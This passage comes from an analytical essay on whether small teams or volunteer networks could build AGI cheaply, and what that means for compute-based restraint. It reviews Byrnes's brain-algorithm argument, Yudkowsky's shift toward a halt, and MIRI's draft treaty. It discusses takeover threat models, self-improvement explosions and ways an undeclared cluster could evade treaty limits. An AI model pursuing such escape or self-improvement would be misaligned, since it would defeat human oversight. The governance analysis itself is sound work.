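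In June 2026 the company Macrocosmos announced distributed training of a model with 100 billion parameters. But a larger model doesn't necessarily mean a larger training run. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* also lists open participation and consumer hardware among its goals for later stages.

The compute used in community training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch calculates that community runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doesn't expect this, because somebody would have to assemble the machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.43e18 FLOP/s at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give 2e25 FLOP, about the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin is a more worrying comparison, since its participants have bought some $30 billion of equipment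 in the hope of profit. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3e27 FLOP. Epoch therefore thinks community networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but won't catch the frontier this decade.

Governments have less control over such a network than over one data centre. They could restrict sales of the chips or act against the organisers, who for now advertise their projects and publish the results. The more participants a run has, the more people governments would have to stop. Epoch concludes that community training sets a lower limit on the size of run that governments can regulate through large data centres. On current figures, a rule aimed at 1e26 FLOP is well above that limit, while a rule aimed at 1e23 FLOP is already below it.

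### If the leaders stopped

Suppose that every developer with a cluster the size of DeepSeek's or larger agreed to stop training stronger models. Nobody would release new frontier weights, and small groups would soon have no stronger models to distil. They could still copy ideas, but only those that somebody had already tried. Restraint by a few dozen organisations would therefore slow thousands of others outside the agreement. Most small groups today depend on what larger developers release, whereas the older pessimists pictured them as independent inventors and so thought that a halt needed everybody's consent.

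The halt would have to include the makers of open models. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped, Moonshot and Z.ai would catch up within months and could then keep advancing with their own clusters, though more slowly than the American companies would have.

Small groups wouldn't stop making progress either, because they could keep improving the weights they already had. Much of the recent progress comes from further training and from giving models more time to think, according to Fast Company Middle East, and both can start from a downloaded model. The danger would depend on how strong the best weights in circulation were on the day of the halt, which is a good reason to restrict releases before agreeing on anything larger.

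Falling compute requirements would also eventually let small groups train a frontier model from scratch. Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, Epoch AI's central estimate, a community run of Covenant's size could match Grok 4 after about four years, or after two and a half if the network also grew tenfold. It would probably take longer under a halt, which would slow research too. Once small groups could train such a model, it would no longer help that the large developers had stopped.

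## Could a new kind of AI, or automated research, bring the old picture back?

Nearly every estimate so far is based on current deep learning, mostly on language models. If Byrnes is right that AGI will come from a learning algorithm nobody has found yet, the falling cost of matching today's models is little evidence about who will build it. His *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) is the fullest recent defence of the basement scenario. He argues for some of its steps and openly states others as beliefs.

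### An algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, more or less runs one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and is repeated across about 100 million small units with six or so layers each. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the simulations based on them are toy models. If one of these theories were correct and complete, somebody could run it on a computer, and the program would learn to see, talk and do science. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful algorithm that people are looking for and haven't found.

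He argues for this step, and it is hard to deny that brains learn by some method we don't understand. The commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* mostly disputed whether the missing part is in the cortex. One, who has modelled a deeper region of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what a language model does, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. On that view, AGI will probably be a language model with some extra parts, and would also need a lot of chips. Another pointed out that several alternatives to the Transformer perform about as well but not much better, and inferred that most gains come from scale. The similar performance is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the alternatives may all share a limitation that the brain doesn't have.

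People also disagree about how much better humans are than AI at learning from few examples. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that developers have made AI much better at this in recent years, and thinks they have mainly widened and improved the data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) responds to the common comparison between a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours and a self-driving car that needs vastly more practice. It points out that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world. If childhood learning explains most of the difference, there is less reason to expect an undiscovered algorithm.

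Byrnes's scenario also depends on language models not reaching AGI. He says he believes this but won't argue for it in that essay.

### From a brain to a gaming card

Byrnes does argue for his hardware estimate, but mostly in his earlier *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He begins with Carlsmith's method of counting signals between neurons:

1e14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 1e13 to 1e14 signals per second

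Byrnes allows one operation per signal. He then says the total could probably be divided by a large number, maybe 100, because a program can carry out the brain's algorithm without simulating its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in an instant, but it would take far longer to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes doesn't justify the factor of 100, but he doesn't need to, since the RTX 4090 can already do about 1e14 FLOP/s.

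He put a 75% chance on one gaming computer being enough to run, at human speed, an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. But the estimate is for three years after people widely know how to build such an AI, so it applies more to followers than to the first builder. In early 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median answer of 3e17 FLOP/s to a similar question, several thousand times what the gaming computer's graphics card can do.

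Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, four times what the card's own memory holds. He kept his headline estimate, partly because he thinks most memories are dormant at any moment.

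He says much less about training. Raising an engineer to the age of twenty takes about twenty times as much brain computation as one year of her work, so a machine that learned like her would need little more hardware to train than to run. In *Foom & Doom 1* he puts training at a thousandth of the compute that developers were using in 2022, but says he won't defend the figure there. His numbers roughly fit together. Training compute of 2e22 FLOP, spread over twenty years, comes to 3e13 FLOP/s, which is within his range for the brain. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks, though it would take about three weeks at peak speed, or two months at 40% of peak.

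Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on both neuroscience and graphics processors, gets a much higher figure from the same synapses. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that GPUs are badly suited to the brain's kind of computing, in which few connections are active at once and each one stores its own memory. Matching the brain might take up to 1e16 FLOP/s of the arithmetic GPUs are good at, and moving data in and out of memory could add to that. Over about 32 years of learning, he gets 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the rental price of 3e23 FLOP at about $200,000 in 2025, which gives a rough idea of what each estimate would cost:

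| Estimate for human-level AI | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost in 2025 | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2e22 | $13,000 | 19 hours |
| Cannell, low | 1e24 | $670,000 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Cannell, high | 1e26 | $67 million | 11 years |

Cannell's lower estimate would rule out a hobbyist, who would need about 300 years on one card. But a start-up could afford the run, which would use only a tenth of the compute needed to reach the European threshold and a hundredth of that needed to reach the Californian one. So for restraint, whether the true compute requirement is below about 1e25 operations matters more than whether Byrnes is right about the gaming card.

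### Would somebody have found it already?

Cannell also doubts that a much better algorithm exists. Over half a billion years of evolution, distant lineages have arrived at similar brain designs, and he thinks AI researchers have now rediscovered the same general solution. He compares this with video games, where programmers needed only a few years to learn what each new generation of hardware could do. Chip designers also keep tailoring their products to today's methods, which puts very different methods at a disadvantage.

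Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an economic reason for the same doubt. In 2021 he debated Yudkowsky about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. He expects AI to transform the economy before anyone reaches superintelligence, because people build and sell inferior versions of a very valuable technology first. If a vastly better method were within reach, somebody would probably have pursued it already.

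Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare. His examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, all of which people could have made many years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproven mathematical conjecture that might turn out to have a short, elegant proof. This is a better example than the suitcase because many brilliant people have tried to find one. But it also suggests that a short answer can go undiscovered for a very long time. If so, there is no particular reason to expect anyone to find the cortex's algorithm within his guess of 5 to 25 years.

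Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a stronger version of Christiano's argument in the comments. He argued that somebody will have a poor version of the new method before anyone has the complete one. The poor version will probably work first on a very large cluster, where scale makes up for its faults, and developers may combine it with language models. He therefore expects someone with a much bigger cluster to have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

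Another commenter supported this with an argument from evolution. Natural selection keeps only changes that help at the time, so each part of the brain's algorithm should have been useful before the next one existed. A third replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

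Byrnes accepts that poor versions will come first. He thinks hardly anyone will care about them, because they'll do nothing that a language model can't do better. He expects the method to look like an obscure academic speciality until it is nearly finished.

### Thirty person-years

Byrnes expects the last 0 to 30 person-years of research to take two years at most, and perhaps no time if a single training run takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent.

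Byrnes argues for this step by contrasting language models with the new AI he expects. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which quickly makes them useful but tends to hold them near the level of the people who wrote it. He expects the new AI to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar. Reaching human level this way is hard, but an AI that gets there can keep improving in the same way. His example is AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. He thinks it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human and very little more to get it far beyond any human.

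Greenblatt disagrees about the games. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and he estimates that an AlphaZero-like program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one. Christiano had made a similar objection in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, when he said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, had been. If Byrnes's AI reached a skilled human level with 2e22 FLOP and then followed Greenblatt's estimate for games, it would need 6e23 to 6e24 FLOP to become strongly superhuman. The upper figure is nearly twice the training compute of DeepSeek V3. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether science resembles Go, but it shows how an AI that started with little compute could still end up needing a large cluster.

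They also disagree about what would slow the work down. Greenblatt thinks the first versions might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and that closing this gap would take researchers years. Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have published perhaps 100,000 papers on the brain's details, and that once someone understood the outline, researchers could quickly find the missing tricks in those papers.

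He has since looked for evidence in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, or about 600 times less. His rough breakdown is

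6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

If researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do, a new method would become efficient soon after its discovery, as he expects. He calls this weak evidence. A reply to an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objects that he leaves out training after pre-training, which lets a much smaller model match a larger one. Counting it would add to the list of improvements that took years to find.

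### How likely is it?

Byrnes expects that once the method is public, so many groups will be able to use it that a government would gain only a little from knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate experiments with toy models that he calls discussing the idea a waste of time. He even worries about public campaigns against language models, because researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful can present their work as the safe alternative.

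Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the whole scenario, in which a team with computing power worth fewer than 32 H100s takes an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. That much hardware could train Byrnes's AGI in about 18 days at 40% of peak speed. Greenblatt thinks a less extreme surprise is more likely, and gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there is a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress.

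Greenblatt's 3% chance for the basement scenario assumes that other groups are not holding back for a sustained period, for example under an agreement, so it excludes the case that matters most for restraint. If the large companies stopped for twenty years, a small team looking for the cortex's algorithm would no longer have to find it before those companies built AGI. The team would lack better language models to help with its research, but it would have much more time. Anyone judging a long halt should therefore put the chance above 3%.

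Language models have improved a lot since Byrnes published his essay. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which sets GPT-5 at 150, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That 16-point gain over GPT-5 took 13 months and is about twice the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

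These gains make it more likely that language models, or systems built on them, will reach AGI first. They don't refute Byrnes, whose test is whether an AI can build a billion-dollar company without human help. In 2026 he still argued, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, that language models get most of their ability from imitation, despite the addition of trial-and-error training. He also holds that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning after its training ends. A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* disagreed, citing a February 2026 method from the Japanese company Sakana AI for updating a language model almost instantly from a document. If methods like this give language models the ability he thinks they lack, he loses most of his reason for expecting a different kind of AI.

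### Tiny models and a $3 billion laboratory

Two very small models seemed to be direct evidence for a route to AGI that needed little compute. Both did well on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In June 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had only 27 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet. Its design was loosely based on the brain, with one slow part and one fast part. It reportedly solved 40% of the first ARC set, more than larger language models had solved.

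ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the model on hidden puzzles. The model solved 32% of them, but only 2% of a harder second set. An ordinary Transformer of the same size did almost as well, so the brain-like design had contributed little. Repeatedly revising each answer helped more. The model had also trained on the example grids from the test puzzles, and most of its score came from this practice rather than from what it had learned on other puzzles.

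In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, did better with an even simpler network. Her Tiny Recursive Model had 7 million parameters, trained for about three days on four H100s, and solved about 45% of the first set and 8% of the second. The gaming card could do that training in about four months. But researchers who later examined the model found that it relied on a label identifying each puzzle, and scored zero when they replaced the label with a blank.

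These models show that a small network can learn a narrow family of puzzles with very little compute. They can't hold a conversation or learn a new trade, and the leading language models have since far surpassed their scores. Going over an answer repeatedly may still be useful, but large developers can do that too.

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes a general method for training AI, which is still a hypothesis. It suggests that brains learn efficiently because they are far larger than they need to be and make very large, noisy adjustments as they learn. A network trained this way might need much less data and compute, but would perform badly until near the end of training. If the method worked, anyone tracking the network's scores would have little warning before it became capable.

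The best-known person to bet on new ideas is Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors and a co-founder of OpenAI. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thought the field was returning to research, because models still generalise far worse than people and a hundred times more compute wouldn't fix that. He noted that the experiments behind the Transformer used no more than 64 GPUs, so a laboratory could test an important idea without the world's largest cluster.

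That supports Byrnes's view of where ideas come from, but Sutskever was talking about research with big computers. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had few staff but had raised $3 billion. That would pay for about 2e27 FLOP, or a hundred training runs the size of GPT-4's, if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. A government could easily find a company like this, since it needs investors and many chips.

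### A small team with a large cluster

AI systems could bring back the small team in another way, by doing the research themselves. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) writes that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but argues that automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence. A company whose AI did most of its research could manage with very few people, but it would still need chips to run the AI and its experiments.

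How far a shortage of chips would hold such a company back depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists have a standard formula for questions like this. If L is research labour, K is the compute for experiments, and both equal 1 today, the speed of research is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. Now let AI supply unlimited labour while K stays fixed. If ρ is −1, research can at most double in speed. If it is −0.4, the limit is about 6 times today's speed, and if it is −0.2, the limit is 32 times. At zero or above there is no limit.

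Nobody knows how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from a decade of data on four AI companies. In their first version, labour replaced compute so easily that a fixed number of chips would hardly hold research back. In their second, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and found that labour could hardly replace compute at all. The conclusion therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

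Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks compute is less of an obstacle than the pessimistic values of ρ imply. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments, and researchers can choose smaller experiments and design them more carefully. But small experiments can mislead, as they did before Chinchilla, and many separate improvements may not work together in one large model. If most efficiency gains appear only when training runs grow, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, automated researchers with a fixed cluster would miss many of them. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says this finding could count for or against an explosion in software progress, depending on other assumptions.

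Cannell adds that every round of self-improvement requires a new training run. By his count, the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could do about 1e26 FLOP a day. If training a human-level AI took 1e26 FLOP, training a successor with ten times the compute would occupy all of those GPUs for ten days. This limit is much looser now because the world has far more chips, including 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* expected software to improve by a factor of 10 to 1,000 over 6 to 12 months before a lack of hardware stopped it. Improvement at that rate is fast enough to be dangerous, but it would happen inside a data centre.

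An inspector could find this kind of small team by its electricity use. Other signs would be harder to detect, because a company with twenty employees does little hiring and has few people who might reveal its work.

### Could automated researchers find the cheap method?

Byrnes expects language models to help discover the method only in the way other software does. He adds that who or what finds it hardly matters to him, because the danger comes afterwards. But it matters a good deal for restraint, because it affects who gets the method first.

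The argument that experiments need too much compute doesn't apply to the method Byrnes expects, because if it exists, testing it takes little compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could complete a training run of 2e22 FLOP in a little over eight minutes, or about 170 runs a day. Automated researchers on such a cluster could try more candidates in a month than a university group could in a career. The large companies would then be the most likely to find the low-compute method, and a government would at least know where to look for the first builder. If the companies searched hard for several years and found nothing, that would be much better evidence against Byrnes than the failure of human researchers so far.

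A halt that only limited the size of training runs would not stop this search, because each attempt would use far less compute than any current legal threshold. Companies could keep their clusters to run existing models, and use those models during the halt to look for a way to build AGI on a few chips. To prevent that, an agreement would also have to limit how much compute anyone uses for AI research, including the many small experiments that current laws don't cover. It would still miss a small group running an open-weight model on its own chips. Such a group might need only one good idea to succeed, though it would search far more slowly.

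## Did the pessimists change their minds, and what restraint do they now propose?

By September 2021, Yudkowsky had given up part of the view he had defended against Hanson ten years earlier. He had once expected an AI to gain abilities quickly by rewriting itself. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an online chat that month in which he took questions from mostly anonymous guests, he said he was unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still learn to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute. He could imagine a company scaling one up to human level or somewhat beyond before any rapid self-improvement began.

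Yudkowsky didn't count this as a win for Hanson. He thought events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because AI had needed less intricate design than either man expected. His point about design is fair, but the improvement came from compute, which Hanson had forecast better. Yudkowsky also didn't expect language models to reach AGI. He said that GPT-3 didn't scale, and that AGI would probably look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by playing them.

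None of this made Yudkowsky more hopeful about restraint. When a guest asked whether his gloom came mainly from technical or social problems, he said technical ones. He argued that even if a handful of leading projects cooperated, somebody else would build an AGI and kill everyone within three months or two years. The projects could prevent this only with a very powerful AGI of their own, which nobody knew how to make safe. The guest said this sounded like a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but that Earth was never going to do that. He took it for granted that there would be no halt and looked for a technical solution instead.

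However, he no longer expected a small team to build AGI first. He now imagined DeepMind doing so, followed by another organisation about a year later. Two years after that, AGI would reach Facebook's researchers, home hobbyists and spies with stolen code.

In a conversation with Ngo the same month, Yudkowsky came closer to accepting limits on chips. Ngo pointed out that controlling compute had seemed a less obvious option before modern machine learning, when algorithms seemed to matter much more. Yudkowsky agreed that a narrow supply chain might make control more feasible. If governments controlled all the training chips, he could believe that the great powers would keep an AGI to themselves for seven years, while better software cut the hardware it needed 44-fold. But this required an AGI that nobody was tempted to make more powerful, and everyone would have to know at which points it became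 dangerous. He expected a real AGI to earn more and more money as its owners made it more powerful, until it suddenly became lethal. He also thought that after another change as big as deep learning, governments would have to control individual GPUs.

When the transcript of the group chat came out, he added a preface at the prompting of Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher. In it, he warned that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try it.

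### The time limit

By 2022, Yudkowsky's argument against a halt had changed. In the fourth point of his essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leader gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, and that over time it will spread to groups with less and less of the world's computing power.

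In 2008 he thought one desktop computer might be enough for a mind of roughly human power. His 2022 claim is about how quickly others follow the first AGI, so it is compatible with a first AGI that needs the largest cluster in the world. He added that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the time limit, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely across the whole Earth.

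A rough calculation shows why he asked for both. Suppose the first AGI costs $1 billion to train, the compute needed falls threefold a year, and computation per dollar doubles every two years. The price then falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year (3 × 1.41). These are the times until somebody could do it for $10,000:

| What stops | Yearly fall in price | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
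| nothing | 4.2-fold | 8 |
| progress in chips | 3-fold | 10 |
| progress in algorithms | 1.4-fold | 33 |
| both | none | never |

The result depends on trends continuing through a 100,000-fold fall in price, which nobody has observed. But at these rates, a freeze on chips alone would gain only two or three years. Halting research would gain much more time but would be much harder to enforce.

Yudkowsky's "unless" described a possibility that he didn't take seriously in 2022, but other people were starting to. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained that safety researchers had dismissed the subject. She caricatured them as willing to spend fifteen years designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness, but convinced that asking many people not to build a dangerous one would be delusional. She didn't claim to know that slowing AI would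 work, and asked only that people judge it by the same standard of ambition they applied to designing a safe AI.

She had two main replies to the idea that nobody can stop a valuable technology. First, she listed technologies that people have held back, including human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Second, she argued that coordination doesn't have to mean a world government. People stop doing things because of stigma, professional rules, lack of funding or a belief that the thing is bad for them. She suspected that her colleagues treated any nonzero force as unlimited, and so saw a regulation as worthless if it didn't stop every dangerous project.

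That is a good criticism of the old argument, which relied heavily on the idea that a single defector would ruin everything. Her examples are less encouraging about AI in particular. A country that clones people gains no obvious power over its neighbours, and a regulator could keep a company's untested vaccine off the market. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in both respects, and restraint on them has been only partial. She lists reducing the supply of compute as one of ten ways to slow AI down and gives it no special weight.

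### A shutdown enforced through chips

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Yudkowsky responded in *Time* with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

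In the 2021 chat he had said that major governments couldn't stop the next builder if they "aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things". So he had not become much more optimistic about what stopping one would take, but he had decided to ask for it.

In *Time*, he gave public opinion as his reason. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, tended to say that maybe we shouldn't build AGI, and this had given him "a tiny flash of hope". ChatGPT had come out four months before the article, so many more people had now seen what such systems could do. Despair about technical solutions doesn't explain the timing, because he despaired just as deeply in 2021, when he expected a campaign of public fear to gain two years at most and worried that officials would take that fear as a reason to build AGI first. Nor does the importance of compute, which he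 had already discussed with Ngo.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that MIRI also turned towards policy and public communication from mid-2023, and attributes the institute's concern to the lack of progress on safety. None of these writers says that they began to support restraint because training runs had become large. Yet almost every measure in the *Time* article applies to chips, and would have been useless against the programming team that Yudkowsky described in 2011. The size of training runs probably didn't persuade him to want a halt, but it let him name steps that a government should take immediately.

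Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the demand in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggested that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI methods should be illegal. McGinnis had argued that a treaty was hopeless because people could do AI research in a garage, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have the treaty cover research on that scale too.

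### The draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write such a treaty. The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team. It sets out about fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

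The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

- Below 1e22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must first approve the run in writing, after they have seen the code and the data.
- Above 1e24 FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 1e23 FLOP is illegal.

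The upper limit is a little more compute than Meta used to train Llama 2 70B and less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous, and because they expected methods to improve before anyone signed.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared facility, and governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and put them under inspection. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Companies could keep running existing models, so ChatGPT would remain available but stop improving.

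People could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without telling anyone, so it matters what they could do with them. An H100 performs 9.89e14 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If training uses 40% of that,

16 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3e15 FLOP/s

which reaches 1e22 FLOP in 18 days and 1e24 in five years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast, and 50% use. Theirs is the safer assumption for an inspector. The table applies both to some figures from earlier sections:

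| Task | Training compute (FLOP) | 16-bit, 40% use | 8-bit, 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | 7.7e20 | 34 hours | 14 hours |
| Limit for training without permission | 1e22 | 18 days | 7 days |
| Byrnes's AGI | 2e22 | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Limit for retraining existing models | 1e23 | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Limit for all training | 1e24 | 5 years | 2 years |
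| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 105 years | 42 years |

So an undeclared cluster of the permitted size is of little use for training a large model from scratch. It is much more useful for retraining downloaded weights, because it could exceed the retraining limit within months without any inspector watching. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, barely enough to hold the largest open models, so the user might have to choose a smaller one. The draft is therefore weakest against retraining, which is also the best route for followers, and every powerful open release before the agreement would make the problem worse.

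The limit on clusters would apply to more people than it seems to. It covers memory as well as speed, so someone collecting RTX 4090s would reach it with the 54th card. Each participant in Covenant-72B, the community training run, needed at least eight B200s, which equal about 18 H100s by Nvidia's published speeds, so every participant would have had to register. Chips that work together over a network also count as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings.

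Scher and colleagues think that unregistered data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach 1e24 FLOP in about ten months. Their plan for finding clusters of that size relies on sales records, interviews with technicians and rewards for informers.

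### Why it has to cover research

Better methods would weaken the limit on clusters just as they weaken a limit on training runs. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years, and to one gaming card after about four and a half. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Since they want a halt that could last for decades, they have to slow the improvement in methods by restricting research.

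They worry more about sudden jumps than about the average trend. They use an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. A steady decline would give governments time to lower the limits, but a jump like that might come with no warning. They also write that kinds of AI other than deep learning would probably need far less compute, and that the agreement would not hold if those succeeded.

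That last worry is a new form of the old assumption that a small team could build AGI with little compute. Scher and colleagues don't expect a few people with ordinary computers to build AGI first, but they can't rule it out, so they would forbid research that they say is normally a bad idea to restrict.

They would ban work that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Governments would interview researchers and protect informers. The authors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

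A police force could handle that number, but it is large for a treaty, and closer to the ten thousand actors in the earlier calculation than to the five. One researcher who broke the rules would usually improve a method only slightly, which wouldn't be catastrophic, but the improvements add up and nobody can take back a published idea. The restrictions would begin with machine learning and extend to other approaches only if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The neuroscientists' toy models that worry Byrnes might therefore stay legal until somebody recognised their importance, and he doubts that governments would ever regulate them.

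### Would it work, and who could abuse it?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information, and adding restrictions as governments become more worried. They also think half-measures would gain little time. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

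A country could also sign and later withdraw. Because the draft leaves the chips in existence, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could then pass the limit for all training in about seven hours, or repeat GPT-4's training run in six days. Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since a country might need a decade to rebuild them, but the authors judged that this would cost too much. They accept a short warning time and rely on permanent on-site inspectors and the threat of a response from other countries. Chips that can prove remotely what they are computing would make inspection less intrusive, and the authors cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop.

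Critics who care about liberty could object to governments tracking researchers, deciding which algorithms people may study and gathering most of the world's AI chips into places they control. Two governments could also block any medium-sized training run in the world, and might refuse a foreign competitor for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up in control of an obedient superintelligence. They point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts what physicists may publish about weapons.

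The reply is aimed at readers who think someone might build an obedient superintelligence. The authors mostly expect a disobedient one that kills everybody, and anyone who agrees with them will think intrusive inspection is well worth accepting to prevent that. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% has much more reason to worry about the inspectors. Most disputes over the draft depend on how large people think that risk is, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

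Delay also means more deaths if AI would have saved lives. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued that somebody who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, and cares mostly about people now alive, would see a thirty-year ban as causing 1.9 to 3.8 billion avoidable deaths. Few people are that confident of a cure. The draft's exception for medical AI addresses only part of the objection, since the commenter thought that only a very advanced general AI could achieve a cure.

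### Higher caps and threats of sabotage

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, wants to stop short of AGI with much less disruption than MIRI's proposal would cause. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes caps of 1e27 FLOP on training a model and 1e20 FLOP/s on running one. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit. It would have allowed Grok 4, whose training compute is speculatively put at 5e26 FLOP, so it would have stopped the next generation of models without banning the current one. The cap on running a model is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, and would prevent an owner from running one system enormously fast.

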